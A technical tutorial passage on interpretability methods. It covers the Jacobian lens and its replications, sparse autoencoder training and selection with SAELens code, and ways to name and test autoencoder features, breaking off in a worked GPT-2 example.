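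Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one vocabulary token, and Gurnee and colleagues also intervened by swapping the amounts of two such directions in the activation. When they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was readable just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". Swaps don't always work. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the paper, cites the test that swapped one concept for another across several kinds of question, such as France for China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. The answer changed to the intended one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 of 192 when the swap was twice as strong.

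The most interesting of the interventions, I would argue from the numbers alone, splits a concept's direction in two.

Gurnee and colleagues split the direction for a concept into a part that 16 of the lens's token directions could rebuild and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The lens therefore finds a small part of the activation that strongly affects what the model can report.

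Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens's probabilities were further from the model's actual next-token probabilities than those of the other two lenses, including the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, since the lens is meant to show what the model is working with, which often differs from the next word.

They report several limits. The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate. Some readings make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are noise. They also don't know whether smaller models have the same structure.

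The reviewer tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages. The tests on translation and misspelt words replicated, but those on rhyme and arithmetic failed, either because the experimenter made a mistake or because the model was weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer's own direction always worked better, so the first swap may have been only a weak version of the second. The reviewer found the paper's main claims convincing, but expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it for generating hypotheses.

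The lens itself causes at least some of the noise in early layers. *R-lens* changes how the derivatives pass back through the normalisation and MLP steps, so that fewer errors build up. In one example, "basketball" became readable on "Jordan" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. But the change did not help on the smallest models tested.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens did poorly in an independent test on GPT-2 small and medium. The tester fitted it on 30 sequences, then checked how highly it and the logit lens ranked the token the model went on to predict for 60 held-out prompts. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did not beat the logit lens at any of the 11 layers. Its median rank for the predicted token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 at all layers.

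A second measure used the tokens one to five places further on, which should have suited the Jacobian lens better. At layer 9 the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats. A gap of 8 nats means it typically gave the token about 1/3,000 of the probability that the logit lens did.

Five further tests didn't rescue it:

1. **More data.** With 150 sequences, the lens still lost at all 11 layers.
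2. **Token frequency.** Both lenses add the same constant score to each token, and this score favours common tokens. Subtracting it made both lenses much worse, but the Jacobian lens still lost everywhere.
3. **Keeping only the largest entries of J.** With the top 1%, the lens suddenly won at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever came first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.
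4. **Skipping the start of each sequence.** Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, which is still far behind the logit lens.
5. **A larger model.** On GPT-2 medium, the tester credited the lens with 1 of 23 layers, but that one was practically a tie: the reported ranks were 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. The gap on later tokens grew with distance, from 5.0 nats one place ahead to 7.3 nats five places ahead.

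The main result is weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than it looks. The test measured agreement with the next token, which the Jacobian lens was not built for and on which it also lost to the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens also works unusually well on the GPT-2 family, so there was little to correct. None of the tests looked for an unspoken concept such as "Mars", which is what the Jacobian lens is supposed to find.

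The small number of sequences is a weaker explanation for the Jacobian lens's results on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences, but found that 10 were enough for it to beat both other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. The large improvement from skipping early positions suggests instead that a few extreme activations were distorting the average. The result on later tokens is harder to explain away, since most of the lens's advantage comes from looking ahead. Present evidence gives no reason to prefer the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, but whether it can find intermediate concepts there is untested.

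### A better result on a 0.8-billion-parameter model

The online lesson *The Jacobian lens* describes fitting the lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B using 100 Wikipedia passages, which took about 11 hours on a laptop. The lesson then scores each lens on Anthropic's six sets of prompts by how highly it ranks the hidden concept at its best layer. A lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
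|---|---|---|
| Misspelt words | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Translation | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Unnamed ideas | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Rhyme | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens scores higher in all six rows, although both scores in the last two are so close to zero that neither lens can be said to work there. Its advantage is concentrated in the middle of the network. At layer 17 of 24, it ranked the concept higher than the logit lens did in about 60% of cases, compared with 16% in the early layers.

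One of the lesson's examples is the French for "The season after summer is". Around layer 16, the Jacobian lens ranks " season" second in the vocabulary, while the logit lens ranks it below 999th. But a model doesn't always make good use of a concept that a lens can read. Here it answers wrongly, giving "année" (year) 67% probability and "automne" (autumn) 2%.

This fit and the GPT-2 test don't contradict each other, because they used different model families, fitting data and measures. The different measures probably account for much of the difference in results. Nobody intervened on the model in the Qwen fit, so the table shows what can be read from the model but not what the model uses. *J-Space* adds one example from Gemma 3 4B, which is slightly too large to count as a small model. For "the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, and the logit lens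 shows "spider" only after layer 26.

### Checks before trusting a reading

The checks in the GPT-2 test are more useful than its verdict. The first check replaces J with the identity matrix, after which the output must match the logit lens exactly. The difference was zero. This confirms that the readout code is correct but doesn't test J itself. Checking J involves changing an activation very slightly, running the model, and comparing the actual shift in the final layer with the shift the derivatives predict. The GPT-2 tester had to do this in double precision because rounding errors obscured the signal in late layers.

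Token frequency can distort any measure based on ranks. In GPT-2, the learned shift in the final normalisation gives each token a fixed score that doesn't depend on the text. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the token's frequency was 0.656. A lens that has extracted nothing will therefore still place commas and common words near the top, and since these are often the right next token, the right token will often rank fairly high. At the first layer of GPT-2 small, subtracting the fixed score worsened the logit lens's median rank from 43 to 910, so much of the apparent early prediction was a preference for common words.

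A control concept deals with this more directly. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies whether models that give in to a majority still represent their original premise, counts how often the entity of interest appears in a lens's top 100 tokens and subtracts the count for a control entity. For a prompt about Mars, the control could be "Venus", so a lens that favours planet names would raise both counts and leave the difference unchanged.

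The next step is to read the tokens the lens returns. Without this check, the win at 7 of 11 layers would have passed as a success. Counting the distinct top tokens over a few dozen unrelated prompts takes a minute, and a very low count means that the lens's output barely depends on the prompt. In the 7-of-11 case, the surviving entries of J traced back to two of GPT-2's three known outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with far larger values than the rest. These coordinates are worth finding in any new model, to check whether a reading holds without them.

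Comparing two fitted lenses can overstate how similar they are. The residual stream carries most of each vector straight through to the end, so every J resembles the identity matrix to some extent. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a cosine of 0.509 between the lens directions of a fully trained model and those of a randomly initialised one. Subtracting the part that passes straight through lowers the cosine to 0.008.

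### Which lens to use

For GPT-2, the logit lens is a sensible first choice and probably the one to keep, because it needs no fitting and the alternative has so far done worse. It is also enough for the last few layers of most models, where the three lenses converge. On an unfamiliar model family, running it first on ordinary text can reveal the signs of failure seen in GPT-Neo and OPT: fragments, repeated input, or the same tokens everywhere.

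The tuned lens suits questions about prediction, such as how early the model's output can be guessed from its activations. It is the wrong tool for finding the model's intermediate steps, because its training pushes it to skip them.

For those steps, in the middle layers of a newer model, the Jacobian lens is the best of the three on current evidence. You may not have to fit one, because Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models. However, a ready-made lens may come from a different version of the model than the one you are using. *Silent Dissent* had to refit the Gemma lens because the published lens came from the base model and the study used the instruction-tuned version.

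None of the three lenses is reliable in the first third of the layers, so failing to find a concept there is not evidence that the model lacks it. If a reading matters to your argument, it is worth following with an intervention. The Jacobian lens supplies a direction for each token that you can use in the intervention, but Neuronpedia warns that swaps on smaller models are easy to overdo and work better on fewer layers.

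## How to train or choose a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of directions, so unlike the lenses, it isn't tied to the model's vocabulary. Training it doesn't change the language model. You can train one in a few hours on a rented graphics card or download one that someone else trained. It matters what the training rewards, because it doesn't directly reward finding the model's features.

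### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Take an activation h with n numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). The encoder turns it into m latent values, z₁ to z_m, where m is usually many times larger than n:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per latent. The latent's score is the dot product of that row with h, plus a fixed offset from b_enc. The activation rule σ then sets most scores to zero. ReLU, the simplest rule, sets only the negative scores to zero.

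The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latent values:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m

Column i of W_dec is d_i, the direction that latent i writes. The vector b_dec is the same for every text.

Training adjusts both matrices and both offset vectors to minimise a loss, averaged over millions of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version:

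L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents, weighted by λ. Most implementations also fix every direction's length at 1. Otherwise training could double each direction and halve each latent value, which would halve the penalty without making the latent values any sparser.

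For example, suppose h = (1.2, 1.6), b_dec is zero, and the three available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h with zero error either from the first two directions, with values 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with value 2.0. The L1 penalty is proportional to 2.8 for the first two directions and 2.0 for the third, so training pushes the autoencoder toward using the third direction alone.

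That preference is the same whether the language model represents one feature along (0.6, 0.8) or two separate features that happen to be active together. The loss is just as low in the second case, even though the autoencoder has merged two features instead of finding one that the model represents.

The penalty also makes the latent value too small, an effect called shrinkage. With λ = 0.1, the loss for the third direction is (2 − z)² + 0.1z, which is lowest at z = 1.95 instead of the true 2.0. The shortfall here is λ/2, or 0.05, whatever the true value, so it matters more for weak latents. For example, a true value of 0.2 becomes 0.15.

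### Activation rules

The encoder must pick the third direction in a single step, without comparing combinations. Suppose its rows are the same three directions and its offsets are zero. The scores are then 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so ReLU keeps all three, and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), twice the correct output. Training can learn negative offsets that push the weaker scores below zero, but these also reduce the score that remains. Most later rules are designed to separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their values.

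**TopK** keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, it returns exactly 2.0 in the example. It needs no L1 penalty, so it avoids shrinkage, and you set L0 directly. The drawback is that a comma gets the same number of latents as a rare technical term.

**BatchTopK** relaxes this by keeping the b × k highest scores across a batch of b activations, so some tokens can have more than k active latents and others fewer (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*). After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the result for one text doesn't depend on the other texts in the batch.

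**JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. In the example, thresholds of 1.8 would keep only the 2.0. The loss penalises the number of active latents instead of the size of their scores. This makes training harder, because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the output, so training has to use an approximate gradient. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the manual for the SAELens software library, recommends training on 2 billion tokens or more with the original JumpReLU loss. It also describes a variant from Anthropic that is easier to train but has more settings.

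**Matryoshka** training addresses feature absorption, which is covered below. It rebuilds each activation several times, for instance with the first 4,096 latents, then the first 8,192, then all of them. The early latents have to rebuild the activation without the later ones, which pushes them towards general features. Training takes longer, and if the first group has too few latents, they tend to mix features.

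Decode Research now recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU, and labels the older designs as legacy (ReLU with L1, TopK and an intermediate design called Gated). BatchTopK is easier for a first attempt. However, TopK did better in one test by Korznikov and colleagues, who built synthetic activations from 3,200 known, equally common features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three features.

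With ReLU and L1, the most important latents recur more consistently across training runs. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points. They took the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most and checked how many had a close match in another run. On GPT-2, the share was 5.5% for TopK, 17.5% for BatchTopK and 100% for ReLU with L1. The toy example suggests that this is because, if k is at least 2, {1.2, 1.6} and {2.0} have the same loss under TopK, so which one it learns depends on chance, while the L1 penalty is lower for {2.0}. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%, so it seems worth adding to any TopK run on GPT-2.

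### Layer, site, width and text

Each autoencoder is trained on activations from one place in one model. The usual places are the residual stream after a layer and, for studying a single component, the output of the attention step or the MLP.

The right layer for a sparse autoencoder depends on where the model holds the relevant information at each layer. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B represents a word's first letter. After layer 17, changing the activation at the word had little effect, because attention had already copied the letter to another position.

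Width is the number of latents, often given as a multiple of n. Common multiples are 16 and 32. A wider dictionary (the set of directions) rebuilds activations better and often has more specific latents, but it needs more data.

A sparse autoencoder can't learn a direction for something that never occurs in its training text. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) mapped the 16,384 latents of one Gemma dictionary and found that a large number concerned programming, which probably reflects the training text. For a chat model, the text should include chats. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) took dictionaries trained on base models and trained them further on real user prompts and the chat model's own replies.

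### Setting L0

Lowering L0, the number of active latents, makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that L0 can also be wrong, because a latent may learn a mixture of features. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are often active together, giving (1, 1), but the autoencoder may use only one latent. For (1, 1), a latent for either feature alone leaves an error of 1, while a latent pointing halfway between them leaves none, so training favours the mixture.

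They tested this on synthetic data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an autoencoder they built by hand from the true features. People commonly choose the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a given L0, which here would have meant rejecting the correct one.

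An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, although many latents were still correct. A high L0 can do more damage than that. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a synthetic test in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but 23.4% with k = 50.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measure the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which rises when many latents contain pieces of the same features. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so the finding implies that they mix features. The measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one, because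 it can be almost constant over a wide range of L0 values.

Other results favour a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues looked for single latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma 2 2B, and the cleanest ones came from dictionaries with an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a sentence stays active on a paraphrase. For rare latents in TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, this rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as k rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. Changing the width made a difference of only about 2 points. Rare latents often have scores just above the cut-off, so a small change in wording can push them below it.

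These studies measured different things, and none gives a number you can copy to another model. If you train your own sparse autoencoder, I would train at two or three L0 values, say 50, 100 and 200, and distrust any finding that appears at only one. If you change L0 during training, I would start high, because in the synthetic tests lowering L0 to the correct value still produced the right features, but raising it from too low a value didn't.

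### Dead latents, splitting and absorption

A dead latent is never active. It has no effect on the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss gives it no gradient and it usually stays dead. One remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Gradually raising the learning rate and the sparsity penalty at the start of training also helps. Counting dead latents takes a lot of text, since a healthy latent may be active on only one token in 100,000.

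Some latents are active on more than 1% or even 10% of tokens. They improve reconstruction but are usually hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty aimed at these latents, which removed all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

Feature splitting occurs when several latents divide up a feature that one latent could have represented. In a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Such a split is mostly harmless if you find both latents. To detect one, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best single latent, add a second latent, and check whether accuracy jumps.

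Feature absorption is more serious because it's hard to notice. In another dictionary for the same model, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on " short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. The direction of latent 1085 contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as in latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

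Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with ablations. Zeroing latent 1085 damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Every "short" starts with S, so the two features always occur together on that word, as in the toy example. If both have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the L1 penalty, while one combined latent adds √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours keeping the general latent inactive wherever a more specific one is active. An inactive "starts with S" latent is not evidence that the model has failed to represent the S.

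Every dictionary tested had some absorption, including ones for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider dictionaries and lower L0 made it worse.

### What a training run costs

Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each run used 500 million tokens and took about 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training on GPT-2 small takes much less compute. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports about 3 hours for 24,576 latents and 300 million tokens. An earlier run with twice as many latents and 1 billion tokens took 20 hours and cost about $10.

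In SAELens, a comparable run with BatchTopK looks like this:

```python
from sae_lens import (LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig,
    LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner, BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig)

cfg = LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig(
    model_name="gpt2-small",
    hook_name="blocks.6.hook_resid_post",
    dataset_path="apollo-research/Skylion007-openwebtext-tokenizer-gpt2",
    is_dataset_tokenized=True, streaming=True, context_size=256,
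    training_tokens=300_000_000, train_batch_size_tokens=4096, lr=3e-4,
    sae=BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig(d_in=768, d_sae=24_576, k=100),
)
sae = LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner(cfg).run()
```

This generates activations during training. Storing them instead saves time if you plan to train several dictionaries on the same layer, but 300 million activations from GPT-2 small take up 922 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

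You may not need that many distinct activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how much of it was repetition. With 1.28 billion training tokens on Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary of about 16,000 latents needed only 20–40 million distinct activations to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance (defined below). Each doubling of the width doubled the requirement, up to 160–320 million for 128,000 latents. Reconstruction also levelled off on Qwen3-1.7B. They didn't test GPT-2, but if the figures carry over, about 40–80 million distinct activations would be enough for 24,576 latents, and 40 million take up 123 gigabytes.

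If the store of activations is too small, it may lack rare features, and the sparse autoencoder can't learn those however many times it trains on the same data. A feature that occurs on one token in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million independent samples. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the risk is probably higher.

### Three routine measurements

Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations:

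explained variance = 1 − mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always predicting h̄. The score has to be reported with L0, because allowing more active latents nearly always improves it. The third measurement is how much the language model's next-token loss rises when ĥ replaces h during a run. All three measurements should use held-out data.

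The GPT-2 small release gives these figures for four of its layers. The model's normal loss is 3.3.

| Layer | Explained variance | L0 | Live latents | Loss after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 4 | 95.8% | 33 | 98% | 3.44 |
| 8 | 92.6% | 65 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

A rise in loss from 3.3 to 3.57 means the typical probability of the correct token falls from 3.7% to 2.8%. The higher L0 in later layers doesn't show that they contain more features, because all layers used the same λ while activations get longer with depth. Doubling an activation's length multiplies the squared error by four but the L1 penalty by only two, so the same λ has a weaker effect on sparsity.

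Explained variance can be high even when an autoencoder misses much of the variance outside one dominant direction. In many models, the outlier dimensions that can distort a lens also put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer. Their autoencoders reconstructed that direction almost perfectly and explained 99.6% of the total variance, but missed about 14% of the remaining variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total but missed 33% of the remainder. The remedy is to remove the direction of greatest variance from both h and ĥ and recalculate the score. Leaving out the first token of each text is enough for some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but not for Qwen-2.5-7B.

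A dictionary with poor scores can reasonably be discarded, but good scores are only weak evidence that its latents are real. Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same scores from autoencoders with partly random directions.

### When to download one instead

If a public dictionary covers your model and layer, it is usually the better choice. Companies have trained public dictionaries on far more text than most individuals can afford, and you can compare your findings with other people's on the same latents. Training your own makes sense for a model that has no public dictionary, for specialised text, or to check whether a finding holds with a different random initialisation.

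*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor for Gemma 3 on 19 December. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) followed with *Qwen-Scope* in May.

| Release | Small models | Sites | Latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 24,576 | 12 to 71 |
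| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 1 million | Several per layer |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | Residual stream | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |

All four cover every layer, though the Gemma releases offer some widths only at selected layers. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30–60 for finding and steering features with Gemma Scope 2. This L0 is well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for Gemma 2, based on their results. Gemma Scope 2 used a form of Matryoshka training, which should reduce absorption.

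A dictionary will return latents for any vector of the right length, so a mismatch produces no error message. Four things have to agree:

1. **Model version.** The Qwen-Scope dictionaries for small models come from base models. For the chat versions of Qwen3, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers separate ones. Google DeepMind puts "pt" in the names of its base-model repositories and "it" in those for chat models.
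2. **Layer.** Gemma Scope counts layers from 0, while the Qwen Team's overview counts from 1. In SAELens, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` means the residual stream entering layer 8, which is the output of layer 7.
3. **Normalisation.** Lieberum and colleagues rescaled activations during training, then built the rescaling into the finished weights, so Gemma Scope takes raw activations. Other dictionaries may expect you to rescale them first. TransformerLens can also subtract the mean from everything that GPT-2 writes to the residual stream. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged but alters the dictionary's input, so use the setting in the dictionary's configuration file.
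4. **Tokens.** Gemma Scope's training left out the start marker, and Qwen-Scope's left out extremely large activations, most often at the first token. Latents at those positions mean little.

The following code loads a GPT-2 dictionary and calculates two of the measurements on a text of a few hundred tokens:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

hook = "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"
sae, cfg, _ = SAE.from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity(
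    "gpt2-small-res-jb", hook)
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
h = cache[hook][0, 1:]                # leave out the start marker
z = sae.encode(h)
error = (h - sae.decode(z)).pow(2).sum()
print("L0", (z > 0).float().sum(-1).mean())
print("explained variance", 1 - error / (h - h.mean(0)).pow(2).sum())
```

The L0 and explained variance, averaged over several ordinary texts, should be close to the published values, here about 65 and 93%. An L0 in the hundreds or a negative explained variance suggests the wrong model or scaling. Being off by one layer is harder to spot, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. Running the same autoencoder on the layers before and after can reveal this mistake, since reconstruction should be best at the layer it was trained on.

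## How to name a feature and test the name

A sparse autoencoder's latents are identified only by number. A name such as "mathematics" is a hypothesis about when a latent is active or how it affects the model's output. A latent can fit its name on every example you have read and still respond to something much narrower, so most of the work in testing a name is looking for texts where it fails.

### From a prompt to a first label

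1. **Encode a prompt token by token** and list the strongest latents at each position. The code below does this for the GPT-2 dictionary loaded earlier.
2. **Open the dashboard of one latent.** For the public GPT-2 and Gemma dictionaries, Neuronpedia has a page for each latent. It shows the texts on which the latent is most active, the spread of its activation values, the tokens it promotes and usually an automatic label.
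3. **Read examples from the middle of the range as well as the top.** The strongest examples often have something in common that the others lack.
4. **Check which tokens the latent promotes.** The dot product of its direction with each row of the unembedding matrix gives one score per token, as in the logit lens.
5. **Write a label, then try to break it.**

```python
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
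z = sae.encode(cache[hook][0])
for pos, token in enumerate(model.to_str_tokens(text)):
    if pos > 0:                      # skip the start marker
        top = z[pos].topk(5)
        print(token, top.indices.tolist(), top.values.tolist())

i = 7029                             # the latent to look up
scores = sae.W_dec[i] @ model.W_U
print(model.to_str_tokens(scores.topk(10).indices))
```

Before naming a feature after a concept, it helps to check whether a simpler rule explains the examples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives a language model a rubric and ten strong examples of a latent. A concept passes only if it fits at least six of the examples and no rule about surface form, such as an exact word or a punctuation mark, can explain them. You can also apply this rubric by hand.

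### What switches a latent on and what it does

The examples on a dashboard show when a latent is active, and the promoted tokens show one thing it does. These can differ a great deal. In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group that made the Pythia models, described a Pythia latent that was active on function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. It promoted tokens such as " her", " she" and " herself". "Promotes female pronouns" is a good label for this latent, but nobody could have written it from the activating texts alone.

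A latent's input side corresponds to its encoder row, and its output side to its decoder direction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret both without running the model on any text. They multiply the encoder row by the embedding matrix to find which input tokens it matches, and the normalised decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to find which output tokens' logits it raises. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the input-side token lists were coherent in early layers and the output-side lists in late layers.

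Many latents don't promote a readable list of tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an average of 24% of latents per layer promoted a coherent group, although the figure depends on Liu and Deng's cut-offs. A latent with an incoherent list may still have a function, such as changing what a later attention head attends to, without directly promoting any word.

### Labels written and scored by a language model

It is impractical for people to read examples for 24,576 latents, so language models write most public labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each latent was active. Then, for each latent, they gave 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a concise description.

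Labels based on only the strongest-activating excerpts were specific but missed many weaker activations. Sampling excerpts evenly across the whole activation range captured more of these, but sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful.

A second step scores the label on texts that the labelling model hasn't seen. There are three common methods:

- **Simulation** asks a language model to predict the latent's activation on every token from the label alone, then correlates the predictions with the real values.
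- **Detection** asks only whether the latent is active anywhere in a text.
- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens in a text and asks whether they are the ones on which the latent is active.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used them for 540 latents from Llama 3.2 1B, at a cost of about $50, including $45 for scoring.

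A bad label can score well if the inactive texts are too easy. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose you test the label "the word 'stop'" on 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones. Few random texts contain "stop", so almost all predictions based on the label are correct. If all 50 inactive texts contain "stop" in other settings, such as "the bus stop", the predictions for those texts are all wrong and accuracy falls to 50%. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. If half the active texts have "won't" instead, predictions based on this label are wrong for those 25 and accuracy is 75%.

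Labels can also fail when used to write new text. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a language model write sentences from a label and checking whether they activated the latent. At layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, labels made by Neuronpedia's method scored 0.30 on this test and 0.65 at predicting activity on existing texts. The paper's own system writes test sentences, checks the activations and revises the label. Its labels scored 0.80 on the writing test and 0.70 on prediction. The gain on the writing test is partly built in, since the system revises its labels using the same kind of test, and there were only ten latents per layer. Still, the 0.30 score is a reason to be cautious about labels copied from a dashboard.

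Even an accurate label may not distinguish a latent from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 latents shared the label "plural nouns". Some of this repetition is harmless, because those 101 latents came from two models and many layers, and one would expect the same property to recur across them. But ten latents labelled "she" came from a single site.

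McCann's remedy is to compare a latent with others that are active on similar texts. You collect texts on which only one of the two is active, and check whether the label predicts which. A label that fits both equally well does no better than chance. (Good scores have a further problem, which is that labels can score about as well on models with random weights.)

### A worked case: "mathematics" in GPT-2 small

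In a learner's two-part series from 2026, a reasonable label turned out to be too broad. The first part used short texts in seven categories: Python code, URLs, mathematics, non-English text, social-media posts, formal prose and everyday conversation. The learner encoded the texts with public dictionaries at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 small and looked for "specialist" latents. A latent's specialist score for a category was the number of texts in that category that gave it an activation of at least 5, minus the number of other texts that did.

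Two bugs initially hid many of the specialists. First, the code counted padding, the filler tokens that make texts the same length. The specialists were inactive on padding, so counting it lowered their averages. After the learner removed the padding, specialists appeared in five categories at layer 6 and in all seven by layer 11.

The second bug was averaging the activations over a text before encoding them. Suppose a latent's encoder row has dot products of 8, 0, 0 and 0 with the activations of four tokens, and its offset is −3. Encoding each token separately gives latent values of 5, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.25. If you average first, the dot product is 2, the score is −1, and ReLU sets it to zero, so the latent looks inactive even though it was strongly active on one token. Encoding before averaging produced specialists in all seven categories from layer 6 onwards.

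With the bugs fixed, Neuronpedia's descriptions of the most active latents matched the category in nearly every case. But this was a weak test, because it used only texts on which the latents were already active. One latent's description also suggested a problem. The latent was strongly active on the mathematics texts at layer 6, but its description was "special characters and symbols".

The second part of the series followed this up with tests of the same content in different forms. Simple arithmetic appeared as symbols ("8-3"), words ("Eight minus three") and a longer phrase ("Three less than eight"). A latent that represented mathematics in general should have been active on all three.

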